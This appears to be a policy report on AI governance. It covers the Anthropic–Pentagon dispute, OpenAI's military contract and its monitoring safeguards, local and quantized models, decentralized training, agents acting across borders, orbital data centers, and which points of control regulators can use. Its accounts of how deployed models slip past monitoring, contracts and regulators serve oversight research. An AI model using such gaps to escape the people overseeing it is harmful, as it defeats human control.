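US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to reach a deal to work on classified military networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI prototypes with uses from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026) obtained the contracts through a lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

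Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed the use of Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It banned uses including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

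The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who took over its AI work in August 2025, told Pirate Wires (2026) that the officials behind the early Anthropic contracts had been inattentive. He also said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles would have good reason to object to that procedure, although Anthropic says it never wanted a role in operational decisions.

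On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

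The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, citing a source familiar with the negotiations, reports that during the final talks someone suggested settling the argument over weapons with a promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic turned this down. On the last morning, the Pentagon offered to remove qualifications such as "as appropriate" from its promises. That afternoon, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude on bulk data about Americans, which could include search histories, GPS records and card payments, and the deal collapsed. In this account, the talks ended over surveillance, so a better proposal for cloud hosting might not have saved them.

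President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations.

Anthropic sued, and its evidence about hosting became central to the case. Claude ran on air-gapped classified systems that defense contractors operated, and Anthropic's head of public sector work testified that the company could not access it, alter it or shut it down there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that Michael didn't dispute this. The government's lawyer said that, as far as he was aware, the Pentagon knew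 of no way for Anthropic to update its products without consent.

The court blocked the measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claims about secret access. A separate case challenged a second designation, made under another law. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while the case continued.

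The evidence that Anthropic couldn't sabotage Claude also showed that the company couldn't enforce its own rules. The August ruling calls the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### What did OpenAI agree to?

On February 26 or 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he would set the same limits as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, but still wanted a deal with the Pentagon (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). OpenAI reached a deal on February 27 and published its account of it the next day.

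OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI criticizes other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Anthropic's position on classified networks. It says its own agreement adds technical and human checks:

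- The models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices.
- OpenAI runs the safety system, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can terminate the contract.

The contract text is less strict than the red lines. It allows use for "all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and what counts as appropriate is open to argument.

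OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen its terms. The published wording supports this most clearly for Directive 3000.09, which is cited by date. The phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date, and a future government could interpret them differently.

On March 2, OpenAI amended the agreement to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. Anthropic's talks had failed over a similar issue. Because the wording covers only surveillance done "intentionally", it is unclear whether it protects Americans whose data the system collects during surveillance of someone else.

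### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI says its cloud deployment couldn't power fully autonomous weapons, because this "would require edge deployment". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* supplies the reasoning behind that claim. The full argument is:

1. A fully autonomous weapon has to make decisions even if an enemy cuts its connection.
2. It can do this only if the model making those decisions is on board.
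3. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud.
4. Therefore they can't power a fully autonomous weapon.

Anthropic reportedly thought the boundary was "less a wall and more of a gradient". As The Atlantic describes it, the company's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Networks can link drones on a battlefield to cloud data centers.
2. The military will want to maintain these links, because the most powerful models are in the cloud.
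3. A cloud model can therefore contribute to an attack, and perhaps choose the target, without being in the weapon.
4. What matters is the model's part in the decision to kill, wherever its chips are.
5. Therefore keeping the model in the cloud doesn't keep it out of autonomous killing.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether one model has to make all the decisions. Drones in Ukraine often divide the work. According to Transformer, a small vision model on a cheap on-board computer judges whether something is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used there, can finish an attack without further help once a person has selected the target. A weapon that must keep working when its signal is jammed needs some software on board, but that software doesn't have to be a leading language model.

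A cloud model could take the place of the person who selects the target. Suppose a model in Virginia directs a drone 8,000 km away. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 80 milliseconds. If the link goes through a satellite 36,000 km up, the signal covers that height four times:

4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300 km per millisecond = 480 milliseconds.

A drone flying at 30 meters per second would travel about 14 meters in that time, not counting the time the model needs to answer. The delay is too long for dodging a tree, but short enough for choosing which of twelve parked trucks to attack. The drone needs a connection only long enough to receive the target's description and coordinates, which might take a few hundred bytes. If the enemy jams the link a second later, the on-board software can continue.

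OpenAI's argument is therefore sound for a weapon that has to do everything alone, but not for one that gets its target from the cloud and then finishes the attack alone. Directive 3000.09 would also count the second kind as autonomous if nobody had to intervene after activating it, because the directive's definition depends on human involvement and doesn't mention where the computer is. Transformer notes that there is no agreed definition, so OpenAI may mean something narrower by "fully autonomous".

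The word "cloud" can also cover servers near the battlefield. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, summarizing The Atlantic's report, says the Pentagon's cloud program aims partly to move computing closer to the fighting. A rack of servers at a forward base could have a much shorter delay than one in Virginia, and the contractor might still sell it as cloud. To hold the Pentagon to "cloud-only", OpenAI would need either a contract definition that excluded such a site or control over which machines got the weights.

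Anthropic's argument shows that a cloud model could direct a weapon, but not that OpenAI's will. Cloud hosting still prevents a drone from using OpenAI's model after losing contact, and it keeps the weights out of drones that an enemy might capture. The Atlantic's source said that whether the server is in Virginia or a war zone is ethically "a distinction without much difference," but that goes too far if a person reads the Virginia server's answers.

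Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, thinks the discussion focuses on the wrong risk. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. A rule that models run only in the cloud doesn't address that risk, because the models behind those dashboards can run in an ordinary data center.

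### Can a supplier see classified use?

OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. To do that, its classifiers have to process the prompts, an OpenAI employee with the right clearance has to receive the results, and that person needs enough information to recognize a violation. Claude Gov met only the first condition. It scored prompts, but Anthropic never saw the scores. OpenAI's announcement addresses the second condition by mentioning cleared staff, but doesn't explain what they can see, how many there are or which company operates the servers.

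The third condition is difficult to meet even with full access to the prompts. Suppose an officer sends the model a list of vehicles and asks it to rank them by how likely they are to be missile launchers. An analyst might spend a day checking the answer, or another program might pass the top result straight to a drone. The prompt could be identical in both cases. In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Amodei argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is in the loop or whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans. He called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The percentages are a competitor's impression in an angry memo that even people sympathetic to Anthropic criticized (Fortune (2026)), but he is right about the missing context.

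Cleared engineers could fill in some of that context by talking to the officers and seeing how the Pentagon connects the model to other systems. This may be more useful than the classifiers. But an engineer who saw a violation couldn't legally describe it to the public or to colleagues without clearance, so OpenAI's response would depend on a few people. OpenAI also might not be able to stop a use it knew about. The Verge's source, whom Transformer quotes, said the classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block anything the government considered legal. Altman reportedly told staff in early March that OpenAI employees "do not get to make operational decisions".

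Anthropic's experience shows that a developer without access to the logs has to rely on business partners, government customers and journalists to learn about classified use of its model. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic couldn't have checked this against the prompts, because it can't see them. Michael also complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The complaint turned out to refer to a comment made to a software vendor.

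Better access would also have given the Pentagon a stronger reason to worry, because a supplier that can enforce its limits by technical means can also interfere with operations. If it can update a classifier at any time and the classifier can block requests, it can interrupt an operation deliberately or by mistake. Michael accused Anthropic of having this power when it did not. OpenAI's safety system would come closer to giving OpenAI that power, unless the Pentagon has to approve each update or the classifiers can only raise alerts.

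### Later agreements

Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026. According to Fudan University, which cites press reports, the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". It also has wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. These terms resemble OpenAI's and leave the same uncertainty about what "appropriate" means.

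On August 31, the Pentagon announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic had been negotiating to join the same portal when the dispute began.

A week later, The Intercept published contract papers that raised doubts about OpenAI's terms. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document indicates that both sides agreed to an expanded version on February 6, three weeks before OpenAI announced its classified deal.

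OpenAI says that the clause came from a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The evidence doesn't show which version is in force. The clause matters because trained refusals are the one safeguard that stays with a model on any hardware. A developer that removed them would depend even more on its classifiers and its contract.

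In the same month, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The August ruling didn't prevent this, because the court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Fudan University's analysis argues that using several companies' models at once weakens each company's ability to enforce its own policies. The Pentagon's move away from Claude in a little over six months supports that view. A developer can still refuse to supply its next model, but doing so gives it little leverage if three competitors will supply theirs.

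### Can hosting replace a contractual limit?

Cloud hosting can enforce a limit on its own if the forbidden use physically requires the model to run somewhere else. A drone that has lost its connection can't use a model in Virginia, whatever the contract allows. But this safeguard depends on who holds the weights. The Pentagon can't copy the model onto a drone if OpenAI alone administers the servers, but if a defense contractor administers them, as with Claude, the contractor may be able to, and only its contractual duties would prevent it.

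Most uses that developers worry about have no such requirement. Mass surveillance suits the cloud because it consists of searching huge databases already in data centers. OpenAI's explanation reflects this. The company lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about autonomous weapons, but for surveillance it cites only the safety system, the contract, existing law and its staff. When critics remained unsatisfied about surveillance, OpenAI changed the contract.

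Hosting is valuable for these uses because it may let the developer see what is happening and withdraw the service. The developer still needs a rule that defines a violation and the right to act on one. A term allowing "all lawful purposes" gives the developer neither if the government also decides what is lawful. European law would not supply the rule for a European army either, because the EU AI Act excludes defense. A military customer and its supplier would have to write the limit themselves and agree on who may check that it is followed.

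## What if the AI runs on ordinary devices, in many places, or in orbit?

A regulator who wants to inspect or stop an AI usually starts with a data center and the company that runs it. But some AI runs on a laptop, and some needs machines in several countries at once. A few AI chips are on satellites, outside any country.

### How a model shrinks to fit a laptop

A machine can run a model easily only if the weights fit in its memory. The calculation is simple:

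memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Take Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that the US developer Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026. It has 26.4 billion weights. Developers have commonly stored each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes:

26.4 billion × 2 bytes = 52.8 gigabytes (GB).

*Quantization* stores the weights less precisely, a bit like rounding prices to the nearest euro. With 4 bits, or half a byte, each stored number can have only 16 different values, but the model becomes a quarter of the size:

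26.4 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.2 GB.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model takes up about 20 GB. That is more than it would need if every weight took only 4 bits, partly because the last four layers use 8 bits and each small group of 4-bit weights needs a shared scaling factor. The company's researchers ran the model offline during a flight, on a laptop whose 48 GB of memory couldn't have held a 16-bit version.

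Rounding lowers a model's quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the usual loss from 4-bit rounding at 1 to 3 points on an index where the best laptop model scored 47. Inkling 2 Mini avoids some of this loss because its developer trained most of the weights in the 4-bit format from the start.

*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions, often including the reasoning, instead of compressing the large model itself. The student can learn from worked solutions that it couldn't have produced itself. In January 2025 DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In data collected by Epoch AI, the student scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while Alibaba's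 own chat model of the same size scored 47 percent. Distillation can move abilities out of a data center without anyone moving the teacher's weights, since the teacher's answers are ordinary text.

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow, because the machine has to read the weights again for every token. For a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, the machine reads about 40 GB per token. That limited a top laptop of late 2024 to about 8 to 12 tokens a second. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion, though it runs some of them three times.

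The hardware is fairly cheap. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI on personal devices, lists a $999 desktop computer and a $599 graphics card that could run models with roughly 8 or 9 billion weights in April 2026. Workstations that could run models with about 120 billion weights cost between $1,999 and $8,900.

### How far behind is a model on one machine?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

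That is still the newest estimate for consumer hardware on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A laptop can run only the smaller open models, which probably lag by more than these figures. Six to twelve months is still a reasonable guess for laptops in late 2026, though nobody seems to have measured the lag.

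Models for laptops have improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory could run at different dates. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory hadn't changed. The scores come from full-precision versions run in data centers, so the laptop versions would do slightly worse. A much smaller model, which needed only 15 GB, scored 46.

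A lag of several months gives a government some time to prepare for a new ability before it reaches people's own computers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if the gap between expensive closed models and cheap open ones shrinks, regulators may need cooperation from many more parties, or enforcement built into hardware. Hardware enforcement would take new technology and a lot of political will.

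### One copy and a million users

A laptop that writes 30 tokens a second, day and night, would produce about 2.6 million tokens a day, or 5,200 answers of 500 tokens, ignoring the time it takes to read the questions. One doctor would never need that many, but answering a million questions a day would take about 190 such laptops, and a billion would take about 190,000.

Data centers run AI models more efficiently than personal devices because they handle many users' requests together. Each time a chip reads the model's weights from memory, it can use them for dozens of conversations, whereas a laptop with one user reads them for a single conversation. A company that wants to serve a whole country will therefore usually rent or build a data center, which regulators can find.

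There is an exception when users supply the hardware. An app with a small built-in model could serve a hundred million people on their own phones without sending any prompts to a data center. The developer would still need to distribute the app, so a government could act against the developer or the app store, but it couldn't easily act against copies people had already downloaded.

The risk from a local model depends on what the user wants to do. One copy is enough for someone who wants help writing a computer virus, but mass surveillance needs a lot of computing power and access to large databases.

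*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while it is running. Big providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But this assessment covers only commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in the coverage. Usage logs, for example, don't help if only the user keeps them.

Two of the five meanings of "where" are of little use for a model on a laptop. Its physical position could be any home or office, and its operator is whoever owns the laptop. The model runs at the edge of the network, and the owner controls the keys and the software. Legal territory still matters, because French police can seize a laptop in Lyon with the right authorization, but they first need a reason to suspect its owner.

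### Training one model at distant sites

Training normally needs thousands of chips close together, because they exchange adjustments to the weights after every step. A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site gets a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps.
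3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and start again from the new version.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how home internet speeds limit decentralized training. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. Exchanging one full update over a typical home connection would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 updates needed to train the model would take about 5,000 years. DiLoCo's developers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. The exchanges would still take about ten years, so developers also compress the data they send.

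Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, shows how much compression can save. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe training it over the ordinary internet. For each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per value would have taken 131,072 bits:

131,072 ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

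The participants also trained alone for 30 steps at a time, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged every change at every step. They saved most of the value of the small changes they left out and added it to later updates.

Covenant-72B was the largest such run over the internet when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the gap with the newest leading models is probably larger. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. That is slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. The result is impressive for the method, but regulators are unlikely to worry about a model roughly as capable as one released three years earlier.

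Epoch AI estimated that the computing used by these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because they would have to assemble an enormous number of chips from volunteers and small companies. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

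Large companies can use the same methods without volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by one company across its own sites from community training over the internet, and notes that developers had already trained several leading models in more than one data center. One reason is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes building smaller data centers near power plants with spare capacity and using them together for one large run.

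*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's newer version, which lets the other sites continue if one fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this version trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions with 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronized training, and matched the quality of training in one data center. That model is small, so the result doesn't show that the method works equally well for the largest ones.

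Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because machines can generate answers without communicating much. For its INTELLECT-2 model, the company Prime Intellect combined answers from more than 800 machines or groups of machines. The machines generating answers used four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

### Would spread-out training escape notice?

Splitting a training run among many sites doesn't reduce the total number of chips or amount of power it needs. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 80,000 H100s six months at 40 percent of their rated speed. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, they would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling.

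Splitting training across sites usually increases the total computing needed. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computing would. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one site to get the same result, though nobody has tested DiLoCo at that scale.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that the largest data centers are impossible to hide but that small sites might go unnoticed, and recommends tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. Tracking chips makes sense because tens of thousands of them leave a trail of sales and deliveries wherever they end up. The location checks that Congress is considering could help, even though lawmakers designed them to catch smugglers. Satellite images and power records would be less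 useful for finding small sites.

Most companies that spread their training across sites don't want to hide it. Google announces its results, and a regulator can ask it which sites took part. For Google, the nationality of the operator and control of the management software therefore still work as points of control. Physical position and legal territory are weaker, because a run in four countries would have no single location and no government could inspect all of it. The US export rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together.

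Covenant-72B had no single operator. Anyone with enough hardware could join or leave, and participants coordinated through a blockchain, a shared record that no one company keeps. The network as a whole had no nationality. But parts of the process were centralized. A *validator*, a program that scored contributions, selected which ones to include. All participants stored their updates with Cloudflare, an American company, and Covenant AI did the final tuning. A court could have issued orders to both companies, though the participants might then have switched to another storage provider.

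A law that applies to whoever releases the finished model avoids some of these difficulties. The EU AI Act's threshold is based on the total computing used for training, wherever it happened, and the Act's duties apply to the provider. The EU would still have to decide who the provider was if a loose group of volunteers published the weights.

### An agent that acts in another country

An AI *agent* is a system that uses a model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. The model only produces text. A separate program finds instructions in that text, such as "search this database" or "send this order", and passes each one to the right tool.

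Suppose the assistant in Lyon can also order drugs for the hospital. The model in Frankfurt writes an order for a blood thinner. The Irish firm's program, running in Dublin, logs in to a wholesaler's computer in Geneva and submits the order. The chips running the model are in Germany, the program that submitted the order is in Ireland, and the order is now in Switzerland.

If the agent orders the wrong drug, the Swiss authorities can get the wholesaler's records. These will probably show a login from the Irish firm, but nothing about Frankfurt. The authorities would need the Irish firm's logs to find out which model made the mistake and where it ran.

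To stop the agent, the wholesaler can cancel its login, the Irish firm can shut down the program, or the cloud company can refuse to run the model. But the Irish firm could connect the program to a different model in another country within minutes, and the agent might carry on with the same instructions, records and passwords. Stopping the chips in Frankfurt would therefore stop one model, but not necessarily the agent.

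Computer crime law already deals with acts that cross borders. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, can apply to a break-in if either the accused person or the target computer was in the country at the time. If a person in Leeds used an agent to break into a computer in Madrid, it wouldn't matter that the model ran in Virginia. It would be harder to decide whether that person intended the break-in or only gave the agent a vague task.

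For an agent, the physical location and legal jurisdiction of the model's chips reveal little about where it can do harm. The model's place in the network doesn't help much either, since a model can use the same tools from the cloud or a laptop. The cloud company's nationality still matters for getting records. Control of the keys and the software matters most, especially the passwords that let the agent into other people's systems. A hospital that wants to limit its agent should start with those passwords.

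### AI chips on satellites

Several companies want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight can be almost constant and no neighbors can object to construction. In May 2025, Chinese organizations launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network. In November, Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. The company used the chip to run a version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and to train a tiny model on the works of Shakespeare.

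Google announced Project Suncatcher in the same month as Starcloud's launch. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027, and to study how groups of satellites could fly close together and exchange data by laser. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centers.

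A cluster at the threshold in the US export rule has about 760 H100s and draws about a megawatt, roughly eight times the maximum that the International Space Station's original solar arrays supplied. Satellites would also have to radiate the cluster's heat, since space has no air or water to carry it away. These engineering problems make orbit a poor place to hide a large training run for now, though more launches might solve them.

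### Whose law applies in orbit?

No country can claim outer space as its territory. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object" while it is in space. Registration works a little like a ship's flag. If the model in the Lyon case moved to a satellite on the US registry, American law would apply on board even while the satellite passed over France.

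A company can't register its satellite in just any country. Under a 1975 convention, a *launching state* must register it. This is a state that launches the satellite, arranges for its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, they agree on which one will register it. Article VI of the 1967 treaty also makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, and requires states to authorize and supervise those activities. A company might still look for a country with weak supervision, but it would need a rocket. If it launches from the United States, it needs a license from the US government.

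Some rules for data centers on Earth don't fit satellites. A satellite on the French registry would be under French jurisdiction but not in the European Economic Area, so hosts of French health records probably couldn't store them on it. The CLOUD Act would apply to data on a satellite as it does to data on Earth, because it doesn't depend on where the data is.

Export controls may have a gap for chips in orbit, because US regulations have long not treated launching an item into space as an export. If an American company launched 1,000 H100s from Florida and rented them to a developer in Shanghai, it isn't clear that the November 2026 rule would apply, much as it may not apply to chips in Virginia. The company would probably need permission to sell the satellite to the Chinese developer, because the regulations cover some transfers of a spacecraft's ownership, control or registration. The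 ordinary export rules could also apply if the company shipped the chips to another country for launch.

Satellites still depend on equipment on the ground. The operator needs ground stations to send commands, and customers need a radio or laser link to send prompts and receive answers. Governments license the stations and radio frequencies used on their soil, so Germany could refuse to let a satellite operator build a station there. That wouldn't necessarily cut off German users, because satellites can pass data to one another and send it down to a station in another country. Small dishes are also hard to control, as Iran found when people smuggled in terminals for SpaceX's Starlink internet service.

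A satellite in orbit is outside any country's territory, so jurisdiction depends on which country registered it. The operator's nationality also becomes more important, because its government has to supervise it. Whoever holds the keys and management software can still stop the workload from the ground, and the satellite's place in the network is much the same as any other cloud server's.

Governments and amateurs track satellites, so anyone can look up roughly where a satellite carrying AI chips is, even though at an altitude of 650 km it circles the Earth about every 98 minutes. But police can't seize chips in orbit and inspectors can't count them, so any inspection has to happen before launch. The chips are also hard to steal and resell once they are in orbit.

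## When is the place of running the right point of control?

A government can regulate AI by acting on the supply of chips, the place where a system runs, the developer, the model or the ways people use it. Controlling where a system runs works best when the harm depends on who has access to the machine, or when the people causing the harm need so many chips that they can't easily hide or move them. It does little to stop someone who needs only one copy of a model to cause harm.

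### Six problems and the layers that can act

"Place" could mean any of the five things people mean by "where", so the last column names the ones that matter for each problem.

| Problem | Layers that can act | Stage | Is place necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival state trains a leading model | Chip supply; place, if the rival admits inspectors | Before and during training | Necessary for inspections and helpful for export controls (physical position) |
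| A foreign government reads prompts | Place | When a machine processes or stores the prompts | Necessary (legal territory, operator's nationality, keys) |
| A customer uses a hosted model to cause harm | Use, developer and host | During use, or in court afterward | The country is mostly irrelevant, but place in the network helps |
| Someone steals the weights | Developer and host; chip supply after the theft | Mostly before the theft | Helpful (physical position, keys) |
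| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Model before release, use afterward | Before release, or after the harm | Irrelevant for one copy, helpful if the misuse needs many chips |
| A developer does dangerous work internally | Developer | During training and internal use | Helpful for inspecting and stopping the work (legal territory) |

A rival government won't enforce American rules about developers, models or uses against its own laboratories. Export controls don't need its cooperation, but they can't stop it from using chips it already has or makes itself. Inspectors could check those chips under a treaty, but only if they knew where the chips were.

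Foreign access to prompts is the problem that depends most on place. A foreign court can order a copy of the Lyon patient's record however carefully the US developer tests its model. The hospital has to consider several kinds of location, such as where the server is and where the company that keeps the logs is based, because a server in Germany gives limited protection if that company is American. Better confidential computing would make territory matter less, since police who seized the server couldn't read the data being processed on it.

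Suppose a customer uses a hosted model to write fraudulent emails. Fraud is a crime whether the model runs in Frankfurt or Virginia. The model's place in the network still affects whether anyone can step in before the victims complain. A cloud company can close the customer's account, but someone who runs the model on their own server has no such account to close.

Every site that holds a model's weights is another target for thieves, so a developer that serves its model from Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo has to secure all three. After a theft, chip controls can still limit how many copies the thief runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights lose value as models use more computing for each answer, because the thief has to pay for that computing. This is more reassuring if the thief is a company that wants to serve millions of customers than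 if it is a spy agency that wants one copy to look for software flaws.

With an open-weight model, the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before release. When the danger comes from work inside a developer, a rule about a building or a model may miss it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, and another that quietly abolishes an internal safety check. Neither failure is a property of any model. Inspectors can enter the developer's offices and data centers, but they first need to know what to look for.

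### Do the four properties hold for deployed AI?

Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. They had mostly training in mind, although they say large-scale deployment is detectable too.

A regulator can find where an AI service runs if the service is large enough. The 58 H100 chips estimated earlier for French hospitals' million questions a day would fit in a storeroom. But a billion questions a day would take about 58,000 chips, drawing some 74 megawatts before cooling, and a regulator could find them from their electricity use.

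Whether anyone can exclude a user depends on who has the weights. A host can refuse to serve a customer, but someone with an open-weight model and a suitable laptop can run it without anyone's permission.

Deployed AI may be easier to quantify than training, at least when a big provider hosts it. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all count the tokens in each request and count reasoning tokens separately. People can argue about what to count in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed runs, or the computing that another model used to write the training data. But a token count is a poor measure of danger, since 500 tokens could be advice about a blood thinner or working malware.

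The market for new chips is still concentrated, and a few companies host most of the leading closed models. Those companies' customers are widely dispersed, and so are the chips bought over the past several years. A rule for hosts can therefore cover a great deal of AI use through a few companies, but it leaves out everyone who runs a model independently.

### What heavier inference does to training thresholds

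Training thresholds suited the way developers used to improve their models. Caputo (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs on existing text, regulators could follow the companies buying the necessary resources and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. The regulatory burden fell on a few large companies that could afford it.

Developers have since found that a model often does better if it reasons for longer before answering. Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with extra training, counting in factors of ten:

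effective training = factors of ten in training + 0.7 × factors of ten in extra inference.

Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and let it use 10,000 times the normal computing for each answer, which is four factors of ten:

24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8.

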